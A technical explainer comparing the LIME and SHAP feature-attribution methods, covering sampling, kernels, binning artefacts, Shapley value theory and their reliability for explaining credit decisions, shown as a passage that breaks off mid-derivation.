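# LIME and SHAP compared: computational cost, sampling assumptions and reliability of local attributions

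## Explaining one prediction with a number for each feature

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explain individual predictions of machine-learning models. Both methods make many altered copies of one input, run the model on the copies and use the results to calculate a number for each feature of the input. The number is positive if the feature pushed the prediction up and negative if it pushed the prediction down. LIME dates from 2016 and SHAP from 2017, and according to *From XAI to Stories* (2026) they are still the two most widely adopted techniques of their kind.

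Loan decisions are a typical use. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, an applicant whom a credit-risk model rejects. The model is a neural network that uses 16 features of each applicant, including the loan amount, the loan duration and the state of the applicant's savings. It gives a prediction but no reasons. SHAP ranks the features, and for Alice the top three are the loan amount, her existing credit lines and the loan duration.

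Explaining a linear model's prediction requires no special method. The model multiplies each feature x_i by a fixed coefficient β_i and adds up the products, so β_i x_i is the contribution of feature i. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that this contribution compares the feature with a value of zero, which may have no particular meaning. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees perform too many operations for anyone to read contributions off their parameters.

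A black-box model is one that the explainer uses only through its inputs and outputs. A method is model-agnostic if it treats every model this way, so it will also work on future kinds of model. The instance is the input whose prediction needs explaining, here Alice's row of data. The set of numbers, one per feature, is a local attribution. It is local because it concerns only this prediction, and a feature that matters a great deal across all applicants may matter little for Alice.

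US lenders have a legal reason to want such numbers. When they refuse credit, they must send a notice disclosing the principal reasons. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The bureau thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender whose model uses 16 features therefore needs to know which few mattered most, and a number for each feature lets it rank them.

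*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has the flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can use medical knowledge to judge whether that is sensible. Developers can use the same lists to find faults that test accuracy can miss. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94 percent of the held-out test posts correctly. However, LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those belonged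 to the atheism class.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish attribution from causal analysis. A large number for loan duration means that changing the duration in Alice's row, according to some rule, changes the model's output. We cannot tell from this number whether Alice would be more likely to repay a shorter loan.

### The procedure that both methods share

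The first step is to choose the units that will each receive a number. In a table these are usually the columns. In a text they may be words, and in an image patches of similar pixels. They can differ from the features the model computes with. For example, a text classifier may run on long numerical vectors while its explanation lists words. The choice of units limits what an explanation can show. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of important patches could explain because the tone covers the whole image. Some columns also belong together as one unit. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) groups credit limit, balance and utilization because utilization is the ratio of balance to credit limit, so changing one of the three alone would produce a record that no applicant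 could have.

A string z of ones and zeros, with one digit for each of the M units, describes a changed input. A one means the unit keeps the instance's own value, and a zero means that value is removed. The units that keep their values form a coalition. A string of all ones represents Alice's row unchanged.

Most models can't run without a value for every feature, so removing a value requires a convention for withholding information from the model, as *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) explains. One can delete a word from a text or grey out a patch of an image, but a blank in a loan application needs another value, perhaps an average or the entry from another applicant's row. The completed row is called a perturbed sample.

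The choice of replacement can change the explanation. Sudjianto and Burakov give an example from simulated credit records, using the same model to compare one applicant with two different groups. The applicant has a recent serious delinquency and uses 53 percent of the revolving credit available. When the applicant is compared with a broad sample of applicants who only just passed, the delinquency contributes most to the gap in score. When the comparison is with passing applicants who have more similar delinquency histories and use 27 percent of their revolving credit on average, revolving credit use contributes most.

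Next the explainer runs the model on each perturbed sample and records the output, usually the probability of the class in question. One run on one row is a model evaluation, and most of the expense of an explanation lies here. The explainer then fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black-box model on the perturbed samples. In both methods the surrogate is additive:

g(z) = φ0 + Σ φi zi

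The constant φ0 is the surrogate's output when every unit is absent, and φi is the amount that unit i adds when it is present. To find these numbers the explainer minimizes

Σ π(z) [f(h(z)) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where h(z) is the perturbed sample that z describes, f is the black-box model and the sum runs over all the strings that the explainer tried. The function π is the kernel, which sets how much each perturbed sample counts in the fit. Ω is an optional penalty on complicated surrogates. The coefficients φ1 to φM are the attribution.

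The choice of kernel can change the attributions even when the model and the rows stay the same, as an invented example shows. In this example, only two of Alice's features count, the amount and the duration, and the model gives her row a 0.80 probability of refusal. If just one of the two keeps her value, the probability is 0.30, and if neither does, it is 0.20. The two features raise the probability much more together than separately, so no additive surrogate can reproduce all four outputs. With equal weights on the four rows, each feature gets 0.30 and the constant is 0.10, for a total of 0.70 instead of the model's 0.80. If the fit has to match the model exactly both on Alice's row and on the row with neither value, as in SHAP, each feature still gets 0.30, but the constant becomes 0.20 and the total is 0.80. A narrow LIME kernel gives almost no weight to the row least like Alice's, so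 each feature gets about 0.50 and the constant is about −0.20, which is not a possible probability.

LIME and KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that follows this procedure, therefore part ways at particular steps:

| Step | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the units | Columns, words or image patches | The same |
| Fill the gaps | In tables, random draws from a replacement distribution; in text and images, deletion or a neutral filler | Values from other rows of data |
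| Run the model | One output per perturbed sample | The same, usually averaged over several replacement rows |
| Weight the results | By closeness to the instance | By the number of units present |
| Fit the surrogate | Usually with a penalty or a cap on the number of features | Without a penalty, and with an exact match at both ends |

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) reach much the same view in *Explaining by Removing*, which surveys 26 explanation methods. They describe each method by how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarizes each feature's influence. For tabular data, LIME and KernelSHAP share only the second choice, since both examine the prediction itself. *The Query Channel* (2026) treats the two as the same kind of measurement problem, in which every string z is a measurement and every model output is an observation. It attributes their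 differences to how the strings are drawn and what the fit penalizes.

In practice, the difference between LIME and SHAP varies between studies. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) runs both methods on strings of ones and zeros, so the kernel and the penalty account for most of the difference. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), LIME instead adds random noise to the values in the row, 200 times per instance, while KernelSHAP masks features against a baseline. Both set-ups are called LIME, but a result for one need not carry over to the other.

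### Where the methods came from, and what "SHAP" refers to

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had two main requirements for an explanation. A person should be able to understand it, so LIME lists only a handful of features. It should also match the model's behaviour near the instance, even if it fails further away. They did not prescribe a kernel, but used one that seemed reasonable, in which weight decreases with distance from the instance.

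In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) observed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a constant plus a number for each feature. They called these "additive feature attribution methods" and showed that only one solution in this class has all the properties they wanted, including local accuracy and consistency. Local accuracy means that the constant and the feature numbers must add up to the prediction. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, the feature's number must not fall. The solution is the Shapley value, which game theorists had long used to divide a joint profit among the players who produced it. Here, it is a feature's average contribution over all the orders in which features could be added.

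LIME's usual kernel does not produce Shapley values, but Lundberg and Lee worked out one that does. Their method, KernelSHAP, is LIME's regression with that kernel and no penalty, so their heading for it, "Linear LIME + Shapley values", is accurate.

The uniqueness result holds only after someone has defined the model's output when some features are absent, and it does not specify how to define it. Chen and colleagues trace several competing versions of SHAP to this choice. Lundberg and Lee were not the first to explain predictions with Shapley values, and they include three earlier methods that do so in their class. They added the link to LIME and faster ways to compute the values.

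The name SHAP often causes confusion because it refers both to a quantity, the Shapley value of each feature for a prediction, and to a family of algorithms that estimate it. Chen and colleagues count 24 distinct algorithms for Shapley value explanations in general. Some are model-agnostic, such as KernelSHAP and an algorithm that works through random orderings of the features. Others exploit the structure of one type of model. TreeSHAP, for instance, uses the splits inside decision trees, which makes it much faster, but it can't explain a neural network or a model that is accessible only through another company's interface.

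A comparison of LIME with "SHAP" therefore means little unless we know which SHAP algorithm was used. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists heavy computation as a drawback of LIME and names TreeSHAP among the alternatives that need less. TreeSHAP does need less, which is useful for tree-based models, but it uses the model's internal structure, while LIME uses only the model's outputs. KernelSHAP is the fair comparison with LIME because it also needs only the outputs.

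### What "reliable" can mean

People who use attributions want to know whether they are reliable, and the word runs together at least three questions.

LIME and KernelSHAP normally rely on random samples, so a second run on the same model and the same row can return different numbers. Repeatability is how little those numbers change between runs. When Hwang and colleagues reran the pipeline on Alice's application, the model and its decision stayed the same, but her savings, checking account and credit history now ranked highest, and none of the original three reasons was still near the top.

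Another criterion is whether similar inputs get similar explanations. If an applicant whose record differs from Alice's by a few euros of credit gets a very different list of reasons, the explanation lacks robustness. The cause may be the model rather than the explainer. If the model has a sharp cut-off that falls between the two applicants, it treats them differently, and an accurate attribution should reflect that.

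The third is faithfulness, or whether the attribution matches what the model does. It is the hardest of the three to check. To see whether an attribution is repeatable, we can run the method again and compare the results. But for a black-box model there is usually no list of true reasons to compare the attribution with, so every test of faithfulness has to use a substitute.

An explainer can do well on one of these properties and poorly on another. One that gave every applicant the same list of reasons, for example, would be perfectly repeatable and robust but useless. Smoothing and similar techniques can make explanations less sensitive to small changes without keeping them faithful, according to the review of earlier work in *φ-Table* (2025). *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) therefore measures repeatability and faithfulness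 separately. The lending study behind *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, by the research organization FinRegLab, also judged explanation tools separately on fidelity, consistency and usability.

Hwang and colleagues distinguish disagreement between LIME and SHAP from disagreement between reruns. In the invented example above, 0.30 and 0.50 are both correct because each solves a different regression. If the two methods rank Alice's features differently, that alone doesn't show an error in either.

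For the lender who has to write to Alice, faithfulness comes first, because a letter that gave the same wrong reasons on every rerun would still fail the requirement to describe the factors actually scored. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) warned that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible for the more opaque models. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, and it is among the 67 documents in PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*. The requirement to give accurate reasons is older than the circular and comes from the regulation itself.

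## How LIME samples around an instance and fits a linear model

Ribeiro and colleagues write LIME's objective as

ξ(x) = argmin L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

The explanation ξ(x) is the surrogate g that minimizes the sum of the loss L and the complexity penalty Ω. The surrogate could be a decision tree or a list of rules, but Ribeiro and colleagues used linear models, for which L is a weighted sum of squared errors, as in KernelSHAP.

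LIME's penalty sets a hard limit on the surrogate's complexity. It is zero if the surrogate has at most K non-zero coefficients and infinite if it has more. Trying every set of K features would take too long, so LIME selects K features with a lasso, a regression whose penalty can shrink coefficients to exactly zero. It then fits those features by weighted least squares.

The original sampling procedure suits text and images, where a component can be present or absent. LIME chooses at random how many components to keep, with every number equally likely, and then chooses at random which ones. A perturbed sample of a ten-word sentence may therefore keep nine words or one.

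The kernel is π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues used the cosine distance, which depends on the share of words that remain. Suppose all ten words are different and σ is 0.25. A sample that keeps seven words is at a distance of 0.16 and gets a weight of 0.65, while one that keeps two words is at a distance of 0.55 and gets a weight of less than 0.01. With these settings the fit is local, because samples that have lost most of their words have almost no effect on it.

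If the black-box model is strongly non-linear even close to the instance, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring the fit on the perturbed samples and showing the result to the user.

### The default procedure for tables

LIME's Python library handles tables differently. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the default code treats continuous features, such as the duration of Alice's loan. Suppose, using invented figures, that a quarter of the loans in the training data run for up to 12 months, a quarter for 12 to 18, a quarter for 18 to 24 and a quarter for longer. Alice has asked for 36 months.

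LIME first divides each continuous column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data and records the mean and standard deviation of the training values in each bin. Alice's duration falls into the bin "more than 24 months".

To make a perturbed sample, LIME picks one of the four bins at random in each column, independently of the others. It then draws a value from a truncated Gaussian, a bell curve with the bin's mean and standard deviation that stops at the bin's edges. If it picks the second bin for the duration, the value might be 15.2 months. In a categorical column, such as the purpose of the loan, it draws each category as often as the category occurs in the training data. The user has to declare which columns are categorical. Patel (2026) points out in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that if a data set spreads occupation over several yes-or-no columns,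 LIME changes each of them independently and produces samples of people with two occupations or none.

The black-box model receives the complete row, including the duration of 15.2 months. The surrogate receives only ones and zeros, where a one means that the drawn value fell into the same bin as the instance's value. A zero for duration means that the drawn duration fell into one of the other three quartile bins, not that the duration is missing.

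LIME weights a perturbed sample by exp(−m/(2ν²)), where m is the number of columns in which the sample falls outside the instance's bin and ν is the kernel width. How far a value falls outside the bin doesn't affect the weight. For Alice, a loan of 23 months and a loan of 6 months each add one to m, while a loan of 60 months adds nothing.

Finally, LIME fits the linear surrogate by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared coefficients. Alice would see a coefficient for "duration > 24 months", which applies to every duration in that range rather than specifically to her 36 months.

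The LIME documentation gives these defaults for tables:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Perturbed samples per explanation | 5,000 |
| Bins | Quartiles; deciles and entropy-based bins are options |
| Kernel width | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |
| Regression | Ridge |
| Features in the explanation | At most 10 |
| Centre of the draws when binning is off | The column's mean in the training data |

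Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as √(0.75 × number of columns). For Alice's 16 columns that would be about 3.5, compared with 3 in the documentation, but none of their results depends on the difference. The cap of ten features has a more visible effect, since six of Alice's 16 features would get no weight. If the cap is above six, LIME fits all the features once and keeps those with the largest weights. If the cap is six or lower, it adds features to the surrogate one at a time.

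### What the coefficients measure

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, as the number of samples grows, LIME's coefficients settle on fixed values with an explicit formula. For feature j, the formula amounts to a difference between two averages:

β_j = (average output when feature j is in the instance's bin) − (average output when it is in another bin)

Both are averages of the black-box model's output over the perturbed samples, weighted by the kernel. For Alice, the coefficient for duration is the average refusal probability of the samples with loans longer than 24 months, minus the average for the samples with shorter loans.

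The theorem requires the model's outputs to be bounded and the instance to lie within the range of the training data. It also leaves out the ridge penalty, but the penalty has little effect with 5,000 samples and a kernel of the usual width. The required number of samples grows with the seventh power of the number of features, and for 10 features and four bins it is more than 10¹⁶, which is impractical. Far fewer are enough in practice. In experiments with 5,000 samples on linear models with 10 and 20 features, the coefficients clustered around the values that the formula predicts.

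A feature the model never uses gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. LIME draws each column independently, so samples inside and outside the instance's bin for that feature have the same distribution in every other column, and the model's average prediction is the same for both groups. Garreau and von Luxburg checked this on a wine-quality data set with a model that ignored the last six columns, and all six coefficients were close to zero.

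That guarantee covers only features that the model does not use anywhere. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) tested LIME on a model that uses one linear formula when a sixth feature is negative and another, with different features, when it is positive. For instances with a negative sixth feature, LIME still gave weight to a feature that appears only in the other formula. This follows from the difference of averages, because a large share of the perturbed samples has a positive sixth feature, and in those samples that feature does change the output. Whether this is an error depends on what one expects from a local attribution. Amoukou and Brunel hold that a feature with no role in the instance's region should get no attribution, and they show that Shapley values also fail this test.

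### Four bins or five

For a linear model, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula is simple enough to work out by hand. Each coefficient is the model's slope for that feature multiplied by the distance between the average draw in the instance's bin and the average draw in the other bins. LIME's coefficients are thus proportional to the slopes, as one would hope, but the multiplier depends on where the bin edges fall.

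Suppose a feature's training values are spread evenly between −10 and 10, a linear model has slope a for that feature, and the instance has the value 1. With four bins, the instance falls between 0 and 5, where the draws average 2.5. The other three bins average −7.5, −2.5 and 7.5, and the mean of those is −0.83, so the coefficient is 2.5a − (−0.83a), or about 3.33a. With five bins, the instance falls between −2 and 2, where the draws average 0. The other four bins average −8, −4, 4 and 8, whose mean is also 0, so the coefficient is 0 whatever the value of a.

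| Number of bins | Instance's bin | Average draw inside | Average draw outside | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 to 5 | 2.5 | −0.83 | 3.33a |
| 5 | −2 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 to 2 | 1 | −0.11 | 1.11a |

Garreau and von Luxburg produced this effect in all ten features of a linear model at once. Each feature's training values were spread evenly over the same range, and the instance was near the centre of that range on every feature. LIME gave the features clearly non-zero coefficients with four bins, but with five bins and everything else unchanged, all ten coefficients came out near zero in 100 repeated runs, which would lead a reader to conclude that no feature mattered.

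Garreau and von Luxburg regard the cancellation as a flaw, because a change in the binning should not erase a meaningful feature. We could still defend the zero, because the instance's value is unremarkable and doesn't move the prediction much compared with the rest of the data. For the same linear model, SHAP gives a feature its slope times the distance between the instance's value and the feature's mean, which here is a. LIME approaches the same figure with more bins, as the last row of the table suggests. This defence explains why five bins give a small number, but not why four bins, the default, give more than three times the SHAP value for the same model and instance.

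### Jumps at the edges and strips across the table

The perturbed samples depend only on which bins the instance falls into, so two applicants who share a bin in every column get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this on the wine data by explaining a second wine from the same bins as the first. The two sets of coefficients were indistinguishable.

The black-box model may still give the two wines different predictions. The wines share a surrogate, and its output for each is the sum of the same coefficients, so it can't match both predictions and LIME lacks local accuracy.

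The explanation can change abruptly at a bin edge. In the four-bin example, a value of −0.1 gives a coefficient of −3.33a and a value of 0.1 gives 3.33a, although the model's outputs differ by only 0.2a. Moving from 4.9 to 5.1 raises the coefficient from 3.33a to 10a. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that such jumps may explain earlier reports that LIME gives very different explanations for similar inputs. The instability would then come from LIME, since a linear model has no sharp cut-offs.

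Decision trees cause a different problem. A tree divides the input space into rectangles and gives each a constant output. For example, with two features of four bins each, a tree might output 1 in one of the 16 grid cells and 0 everywhere else. If an instance lies in the same column as that cell but several cells away, the output is flat around it, and an accurate local explanation would give both features zero. But LIME compares samples in the instance's column with samples outside it, and the column contains the cell with output 1. With the documented default width, the first feature gets a coefficient of 0.22, about two thirds of the 0.34 it would get for an instance inside that cell.

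Garreau and von Luxburg found such artefacts in a tree trained on a function with a single bump. Two instances far from the bump, but within its range on the first feature, still got high coefficients for that feature. Models built from Gaussian bumps show the same pattern. The explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations, so the result carries over to random forests, which average many trees. The artefacts should be weaker in tables with many columns, where an instance is less likely to line up with a distant rectangle. Garreau and von Luxburg also suggest that a kernel based on distances, rather than on a count of missed bins, might reduce the artefacts.

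### Switching the bins off

If the user turns discretization off, LIME draws each continuous feature from a Gaussian with that feature's training mean and standard deviation, measures distances in standard deviations and fits the surrogate to the numerical values. Each coefficient is then a slope that gives the change in the model's output when the feature rises by one training standard deviation.

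In the example with slope a, the feature's standard deviation is 5.77, so LIME now gives 5.77a whether the instance's value is 1, −9 or 10. The sign no longer depends on which side of the average the instance lies, and bin edges can't produce jumps. However, the number no longer describes what this particular value contributed, so it is a different quantity from a SHAP value. A lender reading it would learn that longer loans raise the refusal probability, but not whether Alice's loan is long.

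By default, LIME centres the Gaussian on the training mean, not on the instance. If Alice's loan were three standard deviations longer than average, only about one draw in 700 would be longer still. The library's "sample_around_instance" option moves the centre to the instance, but it has no effect while discretization is on.

Patel compared LIME with discretization on and off, using a random forest that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The main experiment coarsened the age column to see how explanations change, and Patel had to turn discretization off for it because LIME would otherwise have binned age first. Patel measured fit with R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate reproduces, with each sample counted by its weight. Over 120 people, the median R² was about 0.55 with discretization off and 0.62 with it on. These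 figures are not directly comparable because the two modes draw different samples, but in both modes the typical surrogate missed more than a third of the variation. With discretization off, a fifth of the surrogates had an R² below 0.5.

### How local the default is

In the tabular procedure, only the kernel can make LIME local, because the sampling covers all four bins in every column. On average, three quarters of the values in a perturbed sample lie outside the instance's bins. If all 16 of Alice's columns were continuous, a sample would have a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching her bins in every column. Her own row, which the library adds as the first sample, would almost certainly be the only one with that combination of bins.

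The default kernel does little to correct this. With 16 columns the kernel width is 3, and each column in which a sample falls outside Alice's bin multiplies its weight by about 0.95. A sample that shares no bin with Alice still counts 41 percent as much as her own row. This figure is the same for any number of columns, because the width grows with the square root of that number. In any single column, the kernel raises the share of the total weight that falls in Alice's bin from 25 to 26 percent. Default LIME thus compares the instance's quarter of the data in each column with the other three quarters, and averages over nearly the whole training range of the other columns. Garreau and von Luxburg note that a default width this large gives about the same result as giving every sample a weight of 1.

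*Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) found that a narrower kernel only partly corrects LIME's fit near the instance. The test used a random forest that separates two interlocking crescents of points. Reducing the kernel width turned LIME's line towards the nearby class boundary, but the line still didn't follow it properly. The paper attributes this to the global sampling, which favours features that matter overall over those that matter near the instance. A surrogate fitted to samples drawn close to the boundary did better.

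### What the kernel width changes

For linear models under the default settings, the kernel width does not affect the size of the coefficients. The kernel weights each sample only by how many of its features fall outside the instance's bins, so for any one feature it reduces the weight of all the other bins equally, and their average doesn't change. This is why the calculation that gave 3.33a for four bins and 0 for five did not use the width. The same reasoning applies to any model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, even if the effects are curved.

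Garreau and von Luxburg had earlier found a different result in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), the first theoretical analysis of LIME. They studied a simplified version that also used bins, but it weighted each sample by its actual distance from the instance and drew the samples from one Gaussian for the whole column instead of a separate one for each bin. They tested it on a model that computes 10x₁ − 10x₂ and ignores eight further features. With a width of 1, LIME gave the first feature a coefficient of about 11.4 and the second about −4.1, although their slopes in the model are equally steep. With a width of 0.53, the second coefficient disappeared but the first did not.

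A feature's coefficient can be zero at a particular kernel width because distance weights shift the centre of the weighted samples. With a very wide kernel the centre is at the training mean, and as the kernel narrows it moves towards the instance. If it passes through the midpoint of the instance's bin, the average inside the bin equals the average outside, and the coefficient is zero. This can happen only when the instance is further from the training mean than the midpoint of its bin is. The choice of kernel can therefore hide an important feature, but this result doesn't apply to the library's default, where a linear model's coefficient can be cancelled by the number of bins but not by the kernel width.

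Most black-box models are not sums of separate effects, and for them the width matters even with the default kernel. In their later paper, Garreau and von Luxburg show a coefficient on the wine data that changes from negative to positive as the width grows. Amoukou and Brunel trained a random forest on German credit data (1,000 records, 20 features) and explained its predictions for the held-out fifth at two widths, the median distance between records (a common rule of thumb) and half that distance. A fifth of the coefficients changed sign between the two widths, so a feature reported as a reason to refuse a loan at one width could be reported as a point in the applicant's favour at the other.

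Studies disagree about whether a narrow kernel improves the fit. *OptiLIME* (2020) reports that R² falls and stability rises as the kernel widens, and explains that a straight line approximates a smooth curve better over a shorter stretch. On wine data with discretization off, however, *s-LIME* (2022) found that narrow kernels gave poor explanations and that every coefficient was zero at a width of 0.1. The number of features probably explains much of the disagreement. The *OptiLIME* illustration has a single feature, so plenty of samples lie close to the instance. With many features, almost none do, so nearly all the weights are close to zero and the ridge penalty outweighs the data, pulling the coefficients to zero. The default version, with discretization on, is similarly limited because a very narrow kernel leaves only samples from the instance's own cell. These samples are all encoded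 as the same string of ones, so the surrogate can fit only a constant.

There is no accepted rule for choosing a width between these extremes. *Green LIME* (2025) argues that a strongly non-linear model needs a narrow kernel, but that a reasonable width is hard or impossible to specify when the shape of the model is unknown, as it usually is with a black-box model. Garreau and von Luxburg advise favouring wider kernels because the coefficients then vanish or change sign less easily, and they consider the default satisfactory for that reason. The drawback is that the attribution then describes the model's behaviour across most of the training data, and the instance determines only which bins to compare.

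## How SHAP divides a prediction among features

SHAP divides the difference between the model's output for the instance and the base value, which is the output when every feature is absent. Unlike LIME's coefficients, the features' shares always add up to this difference. Each share is the feature's Shapley value, named after Lloyd Shapley, who published the rule for calculating it in 1953.

The difficulty is that what a feature adds depends on which other features are already present. *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, a critical comment on the 2017 SHAP paper, illustrates this with an invented case. An analyst estimates the probability that a health-care worker has COVID-19 from three findings: no dry cough, a fever and a positive nasal swab. The comment supposes the following estimates for an analyst who knows only some of them:

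| Findings known | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| No cough | 0.05 |
| Fever | 0.20 |
| Positive swab | 0.96 |
| No cough and fever | 0.15 |
| No cough and positive swab | 0.93 |
| Fever and positive swab | 0.99 |
| All three | 0.98 |

If the analyst hears about the fever first, the estimate rises by 0.10. If the swab result comes first, the fever adds only 0.03, because the estimate is already at 0.96. The fever's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across all six possible orders of the three findings.

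A table like this one is a value function. It gives an output v(S) for every coalition S. With M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φi = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the feature's marginal contribution to S. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. There are |S|! ways to arrange the features before i and (M − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, out of M! orders in total.

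With three findings, the fever comes first in a third of the orders and last in another third. In a sixth of the orders it follows only the cough finding, and in the remaining sixth it follows only the swab. Its Shapley value is therefore

φ(fever) = 0.10/3 + 0.10/6 + 0.03/6 + 0.05/3 ≈ 0.072

The same calculation gives about 0.842 for the swab and −0.033 for the absence of a cough. Before rounding, the three numbers add up to 0.88, the full rise from the base value of 0.10 to the prediction of 0.98. They must, because the steps in each order add up to that rise, and averaging over orders doesn't change the total.

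### What the uniqueness theorem says

Lundberg and Lee justified this rule by local accuracy, consistency and a third property, missingness. Missingness assigns zero to any unit absent from the instance, such as a vocabulary word that does not occur in the text. It has no effect on a complete row like Alice's. Consistency applies when the feature's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in the second model as in the first. According to their Theorem 1, Shapley values are the only additive attributions with all three properties for a given value function.

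The theorem as published omits the condition of symmetry, which requires that two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same payment. Lundberg and Lee relied on a 1985 result by the game theorist H. Peyton Young that includes this condition, but they believed it followed from consistency. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), a University of Amsterdam thesis, shows that it does not. The earlier comment reached the same conclusion, and both trace the error to the same step in the proof.

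To see the gap, suppose the analyst always learns the findings in the order cough, fever, swab. Crediting each finding with what it adds in that order gives −0.05, 0.10 and 0.83. These add up to 0.88, so local accuracy holds. Consistency also holds, because if all of the fever's marginal contributions rise, the one used in this order rises too. Yet these are not Shapley values, and any weighted average over orders also satisfies both properties. In van Batenburg's example, two interchangeable features each raise the output from 0 to 1 alone and to 3 together. A fixed order gives the first feature 1 and the second 2, while the Shapley value gives each 1.5.

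The theorem holds if symmetry is added as a condition, and van Batenburg's thesis proves this version in full. The thesis also corrects the published formula, whose shares don't add up to the prediction when some units are missing from the instance.

Whether symmetry is reasonable depends on the setting. The comment describes a doctor who examines a painful arm before ordering an X-ray. The examination can greatly change the doctor's estimate of the chance of a fracture, but it would add almost nothing after the X-ray. Doctors nearly always examine first, so giving half the weight to the reverse order understates what the examination contributes in practice. Frye and colleagues dropped symmetry for a similar reason in their asymmetric Shapley values, which count only some orders, such as those that place causes before their effects. Alice's credit model receives all 16 columns at once, so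 no order is more natural than another for the model, and equal weights are a sensible default.

### The value function comes first

The theorem also requires a fixed value function, which is a bigger problem than symmetry. The analyst could fill in all eight rows of the COVID-19 table, but a black-box model provides only the last row, where every feature is present. The other rows depend on what replaces the absent values.

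An example from Lundberg and Lee shows how much this matters. A model computes a sickness score from two symptoms, fever and cough. The score is 0 with neither symptom, 5 with exactly one and 2 with both. The patient has both, so the prediction is 2. Three choices of replacement give three sets of Shapley values for this patient:

| Source of the replacement values | Base value | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|---|
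| A person with no symptoms | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| A person with a fever only | 5 | 0 | −3 |
| A group in which all four combinations are equally common | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The first row shows the version in the 2017 paper. Fever contributes +5 if it comes first and −3 if it comes second, when it changes the score from 5 to 2. The average is +1, and the cough gets the same by symmetry. In the second row, treating the fever as absent makes no difference because the comparison person also has a fever. In the third, both symptoms have negative contributions because the patient's score of 2 is below the group average of 3.

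Every row adds up to 2 and satisfies all the properties for its own value function, so the theorem gives no basis for choosing among them.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that this multiplicity makes the uniqueness result meaningless as an argument for any particular version of SHAP. They add that the properties hold for the value function and need not carry over to the model, so a feature the model never reads can still receive credit under some value functions. Their criticism is right about the common claim that SHAP gives *the* fair attribution of a prediction. The theorem still has some use because it settles the division rule separately from the question of how to treat absent features, which it leaves open. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the model's expected output given the features in S, then simplified the calculation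 by treating the features as independent, an assumption that matters when Alice's columns are correlated.

### From LIME's regression to KernelSHAP

The Shapley formula looks nothing like LIME's weighted regression, yet KernelSHAP's version of that regression gives the same answer. It has no penalty, and it must match the model exactly at both ends, which means that the surrogate's constant φ0 equals the base value and that φ0 plus all the attributions equals the prediction. Every other coalition gets the weight

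π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z|) × |z| × (M − |z|) ]

Here |z| is the number of features present, and C(M, |z|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The denominator is zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite and the regression must match them exactly. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2021) writes the same regression as a least-squares problem over the remaining coalitions, with these two exact matches as constraints. One can satisfy the full-coalition constraint by writing the last attribution as the total minus the others and then solving an ordinary regression.

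A comparison of two features, i and j, explains why these weights lead to Shapley values. Take a coalition S that contains neither feature, and compare the output when i joins S with the output when j joins instead. Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the formula for i gives

φi − φj = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (M − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) ]

The weights in the first bracket add up to 1, so the difference between the two attributions is a weighted average of the change in value when i replaces j.

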